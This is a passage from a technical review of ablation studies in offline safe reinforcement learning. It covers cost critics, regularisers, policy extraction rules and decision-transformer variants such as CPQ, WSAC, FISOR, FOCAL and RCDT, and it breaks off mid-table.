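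CPQ uses the cost critic both to filter rewards and to choose actions, so an ablation that sets ω to zero changes the cost estimates and, through the filter, the reward estimates. To separate the two effects, a researcher could train one cost critic with the ω term and one without, then use one to filter rewards and the other to choose actions.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide an indirect test of the ω term in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data*. They removed all unsafe transitions from the datasets for 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and trained CPQ on what remained. Because every remaining recorded cost was zero, ordinary critic training should learn zero cost everywhere, so only the ω term can systematically raise the estimates.

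CPQ averaged a normalised reward of 0.39 and a normalised cost of 17.58, where a cost of 1 stands for a raw cost of 10. It stayed within the limit on only one task, AntVelocity, with a reward of −1.01. Xue and colleagues set CPQ's training limit to zero, which may explain part of the failure. When the correct cost estimate is also zero, small random errors determine which actions pass the filter.

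Adding simulated violations to the training data lowered CPQ's average cost to 4.33, but reward fell to 0.09. About 40% of the drop in cost comes from HalfCheetahVelocity, where cost fell from 88.45 to 0.01 and reward from 1.35 to 0.18. CPQ now met the cost limit on four tasks, but its highest reward on those tasks was 0.18.

### WSAC compares the policy with the data

Another way to deal with a shared error is to cancel it. WSAC (weighted safe actor-critic), which Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measures how much more costly the policy's actions are than the recorded ones:

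L_c = E[ Q_c(s, π) − Q_c(s, a) ]

Q_c(s, π) is the average estimate over the policy's actions in state s, and a is the recorded action. If every estimate is too low by 4, the subtraction cancels the error.

The drawback is that the behaviour policy replaces κ as the standard of safety. Wei and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the learned policy earns at least as much reward as the behaviour policy and has a cost at most 1/λ higher. If the behaviour policy is unsafe, the learned policy may be too. The permitted excess can also be large. At λ = 2 it is 0.5, on a scale where average cost lies between −1 and 1, which is five times the cost limit in the ablation below.

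The ablation covers three parts of the algorithm. One is the **weighted Bellman regulariser**. WSAC trains its critics as opponents of the policy. The cost critic tries to make L_c as large as possible, and the reward critic tries to make the policy's actions look less rewarding than the recorded ones. Something has to keep these estimates consistent with the data, and for the cost critic it is the penalty:

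β · max over w of | E[ w(s, a) · (Q_c(s, a) − c − γQ_c(s′, π)) ] |

The inner bracket is the Bellman error, the gap between an estimate and its training target. Suppose the error is +1 on half the data and −1 on the other half. The plain average is zero even though the critic is poor. If the weighting w is 2 on the first half and 0 on the second, the average is 1, so the penalty detects the error.

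The **aggression-limited objective** is the rule for trading reward against cost. With L_r defined like L_c but for reward, the policy maximises:

L_r − λ max(0, L_c)

A policy pays a penalty if its actions are more costly than the recorded ones, but it earns no bonus for being safer.

The remaining part, **no-regret policy optimisation**, is an update rule whose average result over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy. An exponential update like CVPO's is one such rule.

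Wei and colleagues removed each part in a tabular problem, which is small enough for the algorithm to store a separate value for every state and action instead of using a neural network. They repeated each experiment ten times. The scores below use that problem's own scale, and a cost is safe if it is at or below the limit of 0.1.

| Variant | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.014 ± 0.006 | 0.788 ± 0.004 |
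| Without no-regret policy optimisation | 0.014 ± 0.006 | 0.788 ± 0.004 |
| Without aggression-limited objective | 0.014 ± 0.006 | 0.788 ± 0.005 |
| Without weighted Bellman regulariser | 0.323 ± 0.061 | 0.684 ± 0.017 |

Without the regulariser, cost is more than three times the limit and reward also falls, so the variant does not simply trade safety for reward.

But the size of the effect may be weak evidence about the weighting. If removal means setting β to zero, nothing makes the critics fit the recorded rewards and costs. They can then rate any departure from the data as bad, so the policy does best by copying the behaviour policy. In these tabular experiments the behaviour policy is a mixture of an optimal policy and a random one, so 0.323 and 0.684 could be the behaviour policy's scores. A row for the behaviour policy would show whether they are.

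A sensitivity test by Wei and colleagues is consistent with this, since performance was almost the same with β set to 1, 0.5 and 0.05. The critics apparently need some connection to the data, but on this problem a weak one is enough.

A more informative ablation would replace the weighted error with an ordinary squared Bellman error. Wei and colleagues make this replacement in their neural-network version to save computation. That version also has a setting, between 28 and 32 depending on the task, that deliberately overestimates cost during policy training. The neural-network version stays within the limit on all four of their benchmark tasks, with an average normalised reward of 0.39 and cost of 0.56. The tabular ablation can't explain those results, because it omits the deliberate overestimate and tests a regulariser that the neural-network version simplifies.

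### A null result on an easy problem

Removing either of WSAC's other two parts leaves both averages unchanged to three decimal places. Wei and colleagues conclude that the aggression-limited objective helps the algorithm earn higher reward without compromising safety, but the reward in their table is 0.788 both with and without it.

If the ± figures are standard deviations over the ten repeats, the experiment could have detected a difference in reward of about 0.004. It found none, so on this problem neither part has a meaningful effect when the other parts are present.

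The parts may still be useful in other problems. In a small tabular problem, several versions of an algorithm can all find the same best policy, leaving no difference to measure. The cost limit also constrains the policy little, since the full method's cost is about a seventh of the limit.

To see when the aggression-limited objective would matter, suppose the recorded behaviour has a cost of 0.30 and there are two candidate policies. Policy A has a reward of 0.80 and a cost of 0.02, and policy B has a reward of 0.70 and a cost of 0.01. Both are safer than the data, so the full objective penalises neither and selects A for its higher reward. Without the max, the objective adds a bonus of λ for each unit of cost a policy saves relative to the data.

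| Objective | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the max, any λ | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
| Without the max, λ = 2 | 1.36 | 1.28 | A |
| Without the max, λ = 20 | 6.40 | 6.50 | B |

Removing the max makes no difference until λ passes 10. Above that, the algorithm loses reward by reducing cost further than the constraint requires. Wei and colleagues let λ go no higher than 2 in their tabular sensitivity test, but it can reach 20 in the neural-network version. The choice of objective could therefore matter in the neural-network version, where they did not ablate it. A better tabular test would use a large λ and a problem in which the safest policy earns noticeably less reward than the best policy within the cost limit.

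### EpiFlow's value regulariser

In EpiFlow, a regulariser rules out a critic that fits its training equation but is useless for earning reward. Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *EpiFlow*, forbid unsafe states altogether and use one critic for safety and reward together. Its value V(s, z) is positive or zero if some policy can start in state s, avoid every unsafe state and still earn a return of at least z. The critic learns from the equation:

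V(s, z) = min{ m(s), γ max V(s′, z′) }, with z′ = (z − r)/γ

The inner maximum is over actions. The safety margin m(s) is negative in an unsafe state, and z′ is the return still needed after the agent collects the reward r.

This equation has an unwanted solution. Let V_s(s) be the best safety value that any policy can achieve if reward doesn't matter. It satisfies the same equation with z left out, so a critic that outputs V_s(s) for every z fits perfectly, and more data would not correct it. Tayal and colleagues found that, without the regulariser, their critic produced nearly the same map of values whatever return they asked for.

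The regulariser penalises the critic whenever V(s, z) exceeds this bound:

min{ V_r(s) − z, V_s(s) }

V_r(s) is the best return available if safety doesn't matter. Suppose that in some state V_r is 10, V_s is 5, and the target return z is 12. No policy can earn 12, and the bound, V_r − z, is −2. A critic that ignores z would output 5, which wrongly marks the target as achievable. The regulariser penalises the excess of 7 over the bound.

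The bound alone doesn't rule out every return that can't be reached safely. If the return of 10 requires a shortcut through an obstacle and the best safe route earns 6, the bound at z = 8 is still positive. The critic can learn that 8 can't be reached safely only by using the equation to carry information about the obstacle back to earlier states.

Tayal and colleagues tested regulariser weights of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on a task in which a boat crosses a river with a current and two obstacles. They call the weight λ, but it is not a Lagrange multiplier. At 0.1, the critic still overestimated the achievable return in some states. Larger weights lowered these estimates and shrank the area that the critic classified as safe. Tayal and colleagues chose 0.25 and warn that too much weight pulls the critic away from its main equation.

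They show the resulting reward and cost only in a plot, and they recommend that other users start with a weight between about 0.1 and 0.5. The sweep is therefore better evidence for a moderate weight than for 0.25 in particular. They also suggest tuning the weight on a validation set, based on reward and safety, which is difficult for someone who can't run the policy.

The equation suggests that setting the weight to zero should mainly reduce reward, because a policy that maximises a critic that does not depend on z is maximising safety alone. An ablation that measured only violations could miss this loss.

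Another sweep on the boat task, with published numbers, varies the expectile parameter τ. This parameter controls whether the critic learns the average outcome of the recorded actions (τ = 0.5) or something closer to the best outcome (τ near 1). Rewards on this task are negative, so values nearer zero are better.

| τ | Mean reward | Episodes without a violation | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −485.86 | 88.9% | 1.95 |
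| 0.7 | −492.36 | 98.9% | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | −496.01 | 99.9% | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | −496.10 | 100.0% | 0.00 |

A more optimistic critic produced a safer policy here, the opposite of what CPQ's design would suggest. The data come from a boat steered at random, so the average outcome near an obstacle is poor even where a good manoeuvre exists. A critic trained to predict the average outcome probably does little to help the policy find that manoeuvre. The sweep doesn't show which estimate has to be optimistic, though, because V, V_r and V_s all use the same τ.

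Tayal and colleagues also replaced EpiFlow's whole critic with the one from FISOR, an earlier method that estimates safety separately from reward. They kept their own method of turning the critic into a policy. Across nine tasks, reward was higher with EpiFlow's critic on seven and tied on two. On HalfCheetahVelocity, for instance, reward was 0.93 with EpiFlow's critic and 0.84 with FISOR's, with zero cost for both. Cost was within the limit for both critics on every task, so the benefit of EpiFlow's critic in this test is mainly higher reward.

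### Generating the violations that a dataset lacks

No regulariser can help a critic locate hazards if the data contain no accidents. Such datasets are common because people who collect robot data intervene before a collision. Xue and colleagues point out that some of the recorded states are therefore only nominally safe. A car travelling fast one metre from a wall has not yet hit anything, but it would have if nobody had intervened.

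Their algorithm, PROCO, creates the missing violations. It gives a large language model a description of the task and its safety rule, and the model writes a cost function in code. The model is prompted to make the function stricter than the rule, so that states close to a violation also count as unsafe. PROCO then checks the function against 100 unsafe examples and the safe data. If the function misses violations or flags too much or too little of the safe data, PROCO sends the model feedback, for up to ten rounds.

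PROCO also trains several models to predict the next state from the current state and action. It simulates a few steps of the current policy from recorded states, with some random noise, and keeps only the runs that contain a violation. It then uses these runs and the relabelled dataset to train a critic that estimates whether the agent can still avoid a violation. It trains the reward critic and the policy only on real transitions.

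Xue and colleagues built their default version on FISOR and tested it on the same 17 tasks as CPQ. Each variant changes one part of the full method.

| Version | What changes | Reward / cost | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | nothing | 0.14 / 0.60 | 15 |
| Without the model | no simulated violations | 0.19 / 1.27 | 7 |
| "Full Model" | all simulated data train every critic and the policy | 0.05 / 0.58 | 13 |
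| Without relabelling | new cost function labels only simulated data | 0.17 / 1.01 | 9 |
| Without noise | simulation follows the policy exactly | 0.14 / 0.86 | 10 |
| Without strictness | cost function follows the stated rule | 0.17 / 1.51 | 10 |
| Without checking | language model gets no feedback | 0.15 / 1.45 | 8 |
| FISOR alone | none of PROCO's parts | 0.50 / 10.70 | 0 |

The variant labelled "Full Model", which is not the full method, sends simulated data to the reward critic and the policy as well as the safety critic. Average cost barely changes, but reward falls by almost two-thirds. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that accumulate in the simulated runs. The result supports their decision to train the reward critic without those runs.

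Some variants rank differently by average cost than by number of safe tasks. Dropping the strictness instruction gives the highest average cost of any variant, 1.51, but still leaves ten tasks safe. Dropping the model gives a lower average cost but only seven safe tasks. Without the strictness instruction, violations occur in fewer tasks but are more severe.

Removing the model raises cost by 0.67, and removing relabelling raises it by 0.41. These effects seem modest, but FISOR's own score changes that interpretation because it completes a two-by-two grid of results with and without each component.

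| | No simulated violations | Simulated violations |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.50 / 10.70 | 0.17 / 1.01 |
| Stricter labels | 0.19 / 1.27 | 0.14 / 0.60 |

Either part alone removes about nine-tenths of FISOR's cost. Adding simulated violations lowers cost by 9.69 with the original labels but by only 0.67 with the stricter ones, so the interaction is about 9.0. The two parts largely substitute for each other, and removing one at a time hides how much each can do. (This assumes that FISOR's other settings were the same in all four versions.)

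Xue and colleagues report safety improvements of over 400% for three algorithms combined with PROCO, and about 1,000% for FISOR. These percentages are the absolute drop in normalised cost multiplied by 100. By the usual calculation, FISOR's cost fell by 94%, which is still a very large improvement.

In a sweep over the maximum number of feedback rounds, the average cost fell steadily, from 1.45 with 0 rounds to 1.35 with 1, 0.90 with 5 and 0.60 with 10. Costs on individual tasks were much less regular. On CarPush2, they were 1.19, 2.64, 3.77 and 0.04 for the same settings. With three seeds per setting, the average supports using feedback, but the results for a single task do not show how many rounds it needs.

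PROCO's advantage also depends on how much unsafe data the dataset contains. When Xue and colleagues put back 10% of the unsafe data, FISOR's average cost was between 6.75 and 7.05 across three random selections, while PROCO's was between 0.73 and 0.76. With all the unsafe data restored, PROCO still lowered cost but lost some reward in doing so, so its advantage was no longer clear.

Xue and colleagues also tested the critic directly, which ablations of cost critics rarely do. They compared how PROCO's critic and a FISOR critic trained on many violations classified each state. PROCO's critic almost never classified a state as safe when the FISOR critic classified it as unsafe. The FISOR critic is also learned and may have errors, but the comparison tests the cost estimates without involving a policy.

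A more cautious critic does not guarantee a safer policy. Xue and colleagues prove that, for any recorded state, adding PROCO either leaves the estimated danger at least as high as before or marks the state as one where a violation is unavoidable. Yet on Walker2dVelocity, adding PROCO raised the cost of LSPC, the method of Koirala and colleagues, from 0.00 to 2.08, and that of CAPS, another offline safe algorithm, from 0.39 to 2.83. The theorem covers the critic's estimates in recorded states, but the measured cost also depends on how each algorithm turns those estimates into actions.

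## How the critics are turned into a policy

Critics only score actions, so two algorithms can train the same critics and still produce policies with different rewards and costs. The difference comes from policy extraction, which has its own design choices and ablations.

### Two rules for policy extraction

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is behaviour cloning with unequal weights. The policy maximises:

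E[ exp(A(s, a)/τ) log π(a|s) ], averaged over the dataset

The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the estimated value of a recorded action minus the estimated value of its state. The lower the temperature τ (unrelated to EpiFlow's expectile parameter, which has the same symbol), the more strongly the policy favours actions with high advantages. Suppose drivers took a bend at 30, 40 and 50 km/h equally often, with advantages of −1, 0 and 1 respectively. The policy then chooses 50 km/h 67% of the time at τ = 1 and 87% of the time at τ = 0.5.

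If the policy is flexible enough, AWR converges to a policy proportional to π_β(a|s) exp(A(s, a)/τ). This is the exact solution to the KL-regularised problem for one state, with τ in place of α, so AWR already includes behaviour regularisation. It also needs the critic's estimates only for recorded actions.

A behaviour-regularised policy gradient follows the slope of the critic instead. For each recorded action a, the policy's own action â maximises:

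w Q(s, â) − ‖a − â‖²

This has the same form as ReBRAC's actor penalty. The squared distance, or reconstruction term, keeps â near the data, and w sets how far the critic can pull it away. The best compromise is:

â = a + (w/2) × (slope of Q at â)

On the bend, the estimate rises by 0.1 for each extra km/h. If that slope continues and w is 60, a recorded speed of 50 km/h becomes a target of 53 km/h. The policy can therefore do better than every recorded driver. But if the car skids above 50 km/h and the critic has not learned this, the gradient pushes the policy to a speed at which the car skids.

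Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* whether policy extraction limits performance more than the critic does. They trained the critic with algorithms that don't involve the policy, so the extraction rule could not change the critic. They tested 16 combinations of environment and critic-training method, tuning the extraction settings for each and varying the amount of data. The policy gradient did at least as well as advantage-weighted regression (AWR) in 15 of the 16 combinations.

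IQL trains a critic to estimate the best outcome available from recorded actions, while SARSA trains its critic to estimate the behaviour policy's average outcome. Both methods were scored on exorl-cheetah, a simulated locomotion task.

| Critic training | AWR | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 71 | 101 |
| SARSA | 78 | 131 |

Switching from IQL to SARSA adds 7 points under AWR and 30 under the policy gradient, an interaction of 23 points. An ablation of the critic that used only AWR would have missed most of the difference between the two critics. The same could happen in an ablation of a cost critic, although Park and colleagues tested no tasks with a cost limit.

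Another extraction rule draws several actions from a cloned policy and executes the one with the highest estimated value. In one test on antmaze-large with IQL, this rule scored 24, compared with 17 for the policy gradient and 12 for AWR. Some safe algorithms add a similar selection step after training, which makes it harder to tell what the extraction rule itself contributes.

### FISOR and the hazard critic

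Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, introduced FISOR, which uses weighted cloning to pursue zero violations. Its hazard critic estimates the worst future violation instead of the total future cost. Each state has a score h(s), which is −1 if its cost is zero and 25 if its cost is positive. The hazard value is:

V_h(s) = min over policies of the highest h(s_t) from now on

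A state is feasible if V_h(s) ≤ 0, which means that some policy can avoid every future violation. Q_h(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first. During training, Q_h(s, a) moves towards:

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max( h(s), V_h(s′) )

If a violation is unavoidable and n steps away, repeated updates give a hazard value of 26γⁿ − 1. At γ = 0.99, this is positive for n up to 324, so an accurate critic can flag the state hundreds of steps before the violation. An unavoidable violation further away than that is wrongly classed as avoidable.

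FISOR weights each recorded action according to the state it was taken in:

- Feasible state: exp(3A_r) if Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, and zero otherwise
- Infeasible state: exp(−5A_h)

The policy imitates actions with a high reward advantage A_r in feasible states, where safety is possible, and actions with a low hazard advantage A_h = Q_h − V_h in infeasible ones. Zheng and colleagues cap the imitation weights at 100 in feasible states and 150 in infeasible ones. They train a diffusion model with these weights, draw 16 actions from it at each step and execute the one with the lowest Q_h.

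One ablation replaced the hazard critic with an ordinary cost critic. Average normalised reward over eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks fell from 0.39 to −0.03, and average normalised cost rose from 0.10 to 1.12. A cost estimate for a perfectly safe state has to be exactly zero, which a neural network rarely outputs, so the variant classified too many states as infeasible. The hazard critic avoids this problem because its values for safe states can be well below zero.

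Two other ablations used six navigation tasks. Replacing the diffusion model with a single Gaussian raised average cost from 0.53 to 2.27. Setting the weight to zero in infeasible states raised it to 4.09. Each variant stayed within the cost limit on only one of the six tasks. The zero-weight variant receives no training in infeasible states, so its result does not show that the policy needs the hazard weights there. A variant that cloned all recorded actions equally in those states would test that.

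Zheng and colleagues also tried a gradient-based alternative, adding behaviour regularisation to an online method that uses a hazard critic. It exceeded the limit on 13 of 26 tasks. On CarCircle, it had a reward of 0.01 and a cost of 45.11, compared with 0.40 and 0.11 for FISOR. However, that method also trains its critics and policy together and balances reward against hazard with a multiplier, so these results don't show that gradient extraction alone caused the failure.

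Koirala and colleagues use AWR twice, first to train a generative model to favour low-cost actions, then to choose among the actions it can produce according to their reward advantages. Adding the reward step raised average reward in Bullet-Safety-Gym from 0.32 to 0.54 and average cost from 0.04 to 0.20. On Walker2dVelocity, however, the policy trained only for safety had a higher cost (1.28) than the policy with the reward step (0.02).

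### How FOCAL uses the critics' slopes

Keswani and colleagues' algorithm, FOCAL, keeps FISOR's hazard critic and its split between feasible and infeasible states, but replaces weighted cloning with a policy gradient. The two hazard estimates for each recorded transition determine how FOCAL trains the policy.

| | Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0 | Q_h(s, a) > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| V_h(s) ≤ 0 (feasible) | Increase reward | No update |
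| V_h(s) > 0 (infeasible) | No update | Reduce hazard |

The top-right cell contains unsafe actions in states where a safe one exists. The bottom-left cell contains contradictions, because a state with a safe action cannot be infeasible. For the other two cells, the policy minimises:

- Feasible: ‖a − â‖² − w_r Q_r(s, â)
- Infeasible: ‖a − â‖² + w_h Q_h(s, â)

Each critic's weight is 2.5 divided by the average size of its estimates, so the critic's scale does not determine how far the action moves.

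The policy is a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model in which an encoder compresses a recorded action into a code of 32 numbers and a decoder reconstructs the action from that code and the state. The loss also includes a KL term, which keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution rather than comparing the policy with π_β. At test time, FOCAL draws random codes and decodes them into actions, without the repeated denoising steps of a diffusion model. In a speed test on Walker2dVelocity, 1,000 environment steps took 1.43 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 seconds with FISOR.

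In feasible states, FOCAL follows the reward gradient without a hazard term. Keswani and colleagues left that term out because reducing hazard further could sacrifice reward for unneeded safety. They prove a bound on how much the hazard estimate can rise between the recorded action and its training target, but a rise within that bound can still make a barely safe action unsafe. The bound also does not cover the actions FOCAL generates at test time.

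As another safeguard, FOCAL filters candidate actions. It generates 16, discards those with Q_h above zero and executes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If it discards all 16, it executes the one with the lowest Q_h. FISOR always executes the candidate with the lowest Q_h, so the two algorithms differ in how they select actions as well as in how they train the policy.

### Replacing the gradient with AWR

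Keswani and colleagues isolated the effect of the extraction rule in the replacement test described earlier. On AntVelocity and DroneCircle, cost swung above the limit during training with AWR but not with the gradient terms. These swings matter because an offline user cannot measure cost in the environment and so cannot tell when to stop training.

The gradient rule therefore seems to make FOCAL's training more stable on these tasks. But AWR is not inherently unsafe on them. In the main results of Keswani and colleagues, FISOR has zero cost on both tasks, and the AWR-based method of Koirala and colleagues has costs of 0.69 and 0.00. The problem may come from combining AWR with FOCAL's actor and its preference for high-reward candidates.

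The AWR version might also need different settings. It uses the weight caps from FISOR's code, but Keswani and colleagues list no temperature for it among their hyperparameters and report no search for one. Too low a temperature would make the policy depend on a few highly weighted actions, and a higher one might remove the swings.

The full evaluation covers 26 tasks, but the ablation uses only two and leaves out all nine driving tasks and all four navigation tasks. FOCAL's final cost is zero on both ablation tasks but between 0.65 and 0.91 on the navigation tasks. The navigation tasks are a harder test of extraction because a small change in the policy could push their cost over the limit.

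### What the variance theorem covers

Keswani and colleagues argue that AWR amplifies critic errors because it puts them inside an exponential. Suppose an action's true advantage is zero, and the estimate has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If critic training were repeated many times, the standard deviation of the action's AWR weight would be:

exp(σ²/2τ²) √( exp(σ²/τ²) − 1 )

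For the gradient rule, the variance of the policy update has a proven upper bound proportional to σ², so its standard deviation is at most a multiple of σ.

The theorem assumes that AWR's weights are uncapped, but the version in the experiment caps them. In a calculation with FISOR's reward temperature of 1/3 and weight cap of 100, the cap changes the result greatly.

| Error σ | Spread of uncapped weight | Spread of capped weight | Gradient bound (σ = 0.5 set to 1) |
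|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 8,100 | 27 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 41 | 4 |

As the error grows fourfold, the capped spread grows about sixfold, which is much closer to the gradient bound's fourfold growth than to the uncapped explosion. It can never exceed 50, because the weight always lies between 0 and 100. (The last column is on a different scale, so only its growth is comparable.)

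Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the cap prevents AWR from distinguishing a good action from an excellent one. With these settings, all actions with an estimated advantage above about 1.54 receive the same weight. This bias might explain the swings in cost just as well as variance could. Recording the weights during training would show how often they reach the cap.

The theorem also describes the update from a single transition across repeated critic training, while the experiment measures a policy's cost across whole episodes. Testing AWR without the cap would at least match the theorem's assumption. If cost varied far more without the cap than with it, that would support the proposed explanation.

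### How much the filter does

Both versions in the replacement test use the filter, which can hide differences between the policies. Suppose one policy generates safe actions 30% of the time and another 60%. If 16 actions are drawn independently, the chance that at least one is safe is above 99% for both policies, so with an accurate hazard critic they would look almost equally safe.

The filter could also exaggerate a difference. It picks the candidate with the highest estimated reward among those that pass, so it favours actions that the critics overrate. A policy that generates more varied actions gives the filter more overrated actions to choose from.

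Keswani and colleagues varied the number of candidates on five tasks, using the gradient version. Cost stayed within the limit on every task even with a single candidate, which leaves nothing to filter. On HopperVelocity, going from one candidate to 16 raised reward from 0.50 to 0.83 and cut cost from 0.40 to zero. On Walker2dVelocity, reward fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.72, and cost fell from 0.50 to 0.42. The filter is therefore not needed to meet the limit on these tasks, but it can have a large effect on reward.

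That sweep did not include AntVelocity, DroneCircle or the AWR version. Testing both extraction rules with one candidate and with 16 would separate the policy's contribution from the filter's. This test would require no additional training, since the number of candidates matters only at test time.

The filter also depends on an imperfect hazard critic. On three tasks where violations occurred, the critic rated the executed action as safe at 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps before or during a violation. These figures may overstate its errors, because a step counts as unsafe if a violation happens later in the episode, even if a later action caused the violation.

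### Fixed and adaptive latent scales

FOCAL also adjusts how widely it samples codes. It draws them from a normal distribution whose standard deviation, σ_z, is −V_h(s) clipped to between 0.1 and 1. This is meant to produce more typical actions when danger is close. Keswani and colleagues compared this rule with three fixed scales, always using 16 candidates. Each cell lists normalised reward, then normalised cost.

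| Scale σ_z | AntVelocity | CarGoal1 | CarRun | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.76 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 1.63 | 0.82 / 0.00 | 0.56 / 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 1.36 | 0.82 / 0.00 | 0.56 / 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 / 0.00 | 0.59 / 1.43 | 0.75 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 1.33 |
| Adaptive | 0.81 / 0.00 | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 0.58 |

The adaptive scale is the only one that meets the limit on all four tasks. Its clearest advantage is on CarGoal1, where no fixed scale meets the limit. On CarRun, it barely differs from the two larger fixed scales.

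The fixed scales differ less in practice than their nominal values because FOCAL clips each number in a code to between −0.5 and 0.5 after drawing it. At σ_z = 1.0, clipping changes about 62% of the numbers and reduces their actual standard deviation to 0.43. At σ_z = 0.5, the actual standard deviation is 0.36. The costs on DroneRun are 0.80 and 1.26, respectively. Such a large gap between similar settings suggests that noise accounts for some of the differences in the table.

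On DroneRun, the narrowest fixed scale has the highest cost, so the results also don't support the idea that narrower sampling is always safer. If the adaptive rule helps, it is probably because it samples differently in different states. But during evaluation on DroneRun, the rule assigned either the minimum or the maximum scale to 61% of states. A simple switch between those two values might work as well, and replacing the adaptive rule with one would test whether the values in between matter.

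### Other FOCAL ablations

Removing the rule that skips contradictory transitions made little difference to reward or cost on AntVelocity. Fewer than 5% of the transitions in each training batch were contradictory, so the rule skipped few of them. The result may not hold for datasets on which the critics contradict each other more often.

Keswani and colleagues also retrained FOCAL on only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost. The policies had zero cost on all three tasks tested, even though the average cost of the retained trajectories was above the limit of 10 in each dataset. Reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on AntVelocity and from 0.83 to 0.27 on HopperVelocity, but only from 0.95 to 0.94 on HalfCheetahVelocity. With fewer examples near the safety boundary, the hazard critic may rule out fast actions that are safe. The smaller dataset could also explain the lower reward, and a control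 trained on a random 20% of trajectories would help distinguish between the two explanations.

With only a random quarter of the trajectories kept, FOCAL and FISOR both stayed within the limit on four tasks. FOCAL had the lower cost on AntRun (0.02 against 0.67), and FISOR had the lower cost on DroneCircle (0.07 against 0.53). The two algorithms differ in extraction rule, generative model and candidate selection, so these results cannot show which of the three caused the differences in cost.

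## Several components switched on and off together

The PROCO results showed that removing one part at a time can hide most of that part's effect when another part can compensate for it. Two 2026 studies switch three or four parts on and off in different combinations. Both start from the constrained decision transformer (CDT).

### Predicting actions from targets

CDT is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and it learns by imitation. At each step, it receives a short history of states and actions along with two targets, the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed. During training, these targets are the reward and cost that the recorded episode went on to accumulate. At test time, the user chooses them, so a single trained policy can serve several cost limits. If the user asks for a reward of 80 and a cost of 10, and the first action brings a reward of 2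 and a cost of 1, the next targets are 78 and 9.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the policy becomes:

π(a|s) = π_β(a|s) × P(R and C match the targets | s, a) / P(R and C match the targets | s)

BC-Safe follows the same formula, but its only condition is that cost stays within the limit. Matching both targets is a narrower condition, so the data may contain few examples that meet it. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* bounds the shortfall in reward by a constant times ε(1/p + 2)H². Here p is the smallest chance, over starting states, that a recorded episode hits the targets, H is the episode length, and ε is the chance that a step has an unpredictable outcome. With p = 0.01, H = 1,000 and ε = 0.000001, the expression equals 102. The corresponding bound for cost, as printed, limits how far cost can fall below its target, but a safety guarantee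 would have to limit how far cost can rise above the target.

A user can also request a combination of reward and cost that is impossible to achieve. If no recorded episode earned a reward of 80 at a cost of 10, for example, a network asked for both may meet one target and miss the other. Liu and colleagues therefore augment the data by taking the highest-reward trajectory within the cost target, keeping its actions and raising its reward and cost labels to match the request. If that trajectory earned 60 at a cost of 8, they add 20 to its reward labels and 2 to its cost labels. The network learns to respond to such requests with the best safe behaviour on record.

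CDT's other main change from earlier decision transformers is a stochastic policy, which outputs a bell curve over actions instead of a single action. A small entropy bonus keeps the curve from becoming too narrow. Liu and colleagues removed the two changes one at a time, and also tested a plain decision transformer with a cost target but neither change. The results form a two-by-two grid, averaged here over five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, with normalised reward followed by normalised cost in each cell.

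| | Single action | Stochastic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 0.86 / 4.42 | 0.85 / 1.54 |
| With augmentation | 0.86 / 4.55 | 0.83 / 0.72 |

Augmentation appears to help only with a stochastic policy, where it cuts cost by 0.82. With single actions, cost rises slightly. The interaction in cost is −0.95, which suggests that augmentation and the stochastic policy reinforce each other.

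But that pattern comes from one task, CarRun, where the single-action policies have costs of 11.83 without augmentation and 17.53 with it. On the other four tasks, augmentation lowers the average cost from 2.57 to 1.30 with single actions and from 1.45 to 0.79 with a stochastic policy. The interaction across these four tasks is +0.60, so augmentation and the stochastic policy partly substitute for each other. An interaction combines four noisy averages, and an outlier in any of them can reverse its sign.

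### RCDT's three additions

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduces RCDT, which adds three parts to CDT. Its policy maximises:

E[ W log π(a | s, targets) ] + w E[ Q_r(s, â) ] − λ E[ Q_c(s, â) ]

Here a is the recorded action and â is the policy's own. The first term is CDT's imitation objective with **trajectory weighting (W)**. The weight of each trajectory rises with its total reward and falls as its total cost passes a reference level:

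W = exp(k₁R) / (1 + exp(−k₂(c_ref − C)))

With k₂ = 0.1, for example, the cost factor is 0.88 for a trajectory whose cost is 20 below the reference level and 0.12 for one whose cost is 20 above it. Switching W off removes the preferences for both high reward and low cost.

The second term is **Q-value guidance (Q)**, which pulls the policy towards actions that the reward critic rates highly. The third is the **cumulative-cost penalty (C)**. Its weight λ adapts like a Lagrange multiplier to hold the cost critic's average estimate to 10. If that critic discounts future cost at γ = 0.99, an estimate of 10 corresponds to an episode cost of about 100 in a 1,000-step task. The penalty would then fade before the policy's cost fell to the evaluation limits of 20, 40 and 80. Recording λ would show whether this happened.

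RCDT's designers tested five of the eight combinations on three of the speed-limit tasks.

| Variant | Parts on | SwimmerVelocity | HopperVelocity | Walker2dVelocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | none | 0.63 / 0.30 | 0.61 / 0.22 | 0.79 / 0.03 |
| WQDT | W, Q | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.08 |
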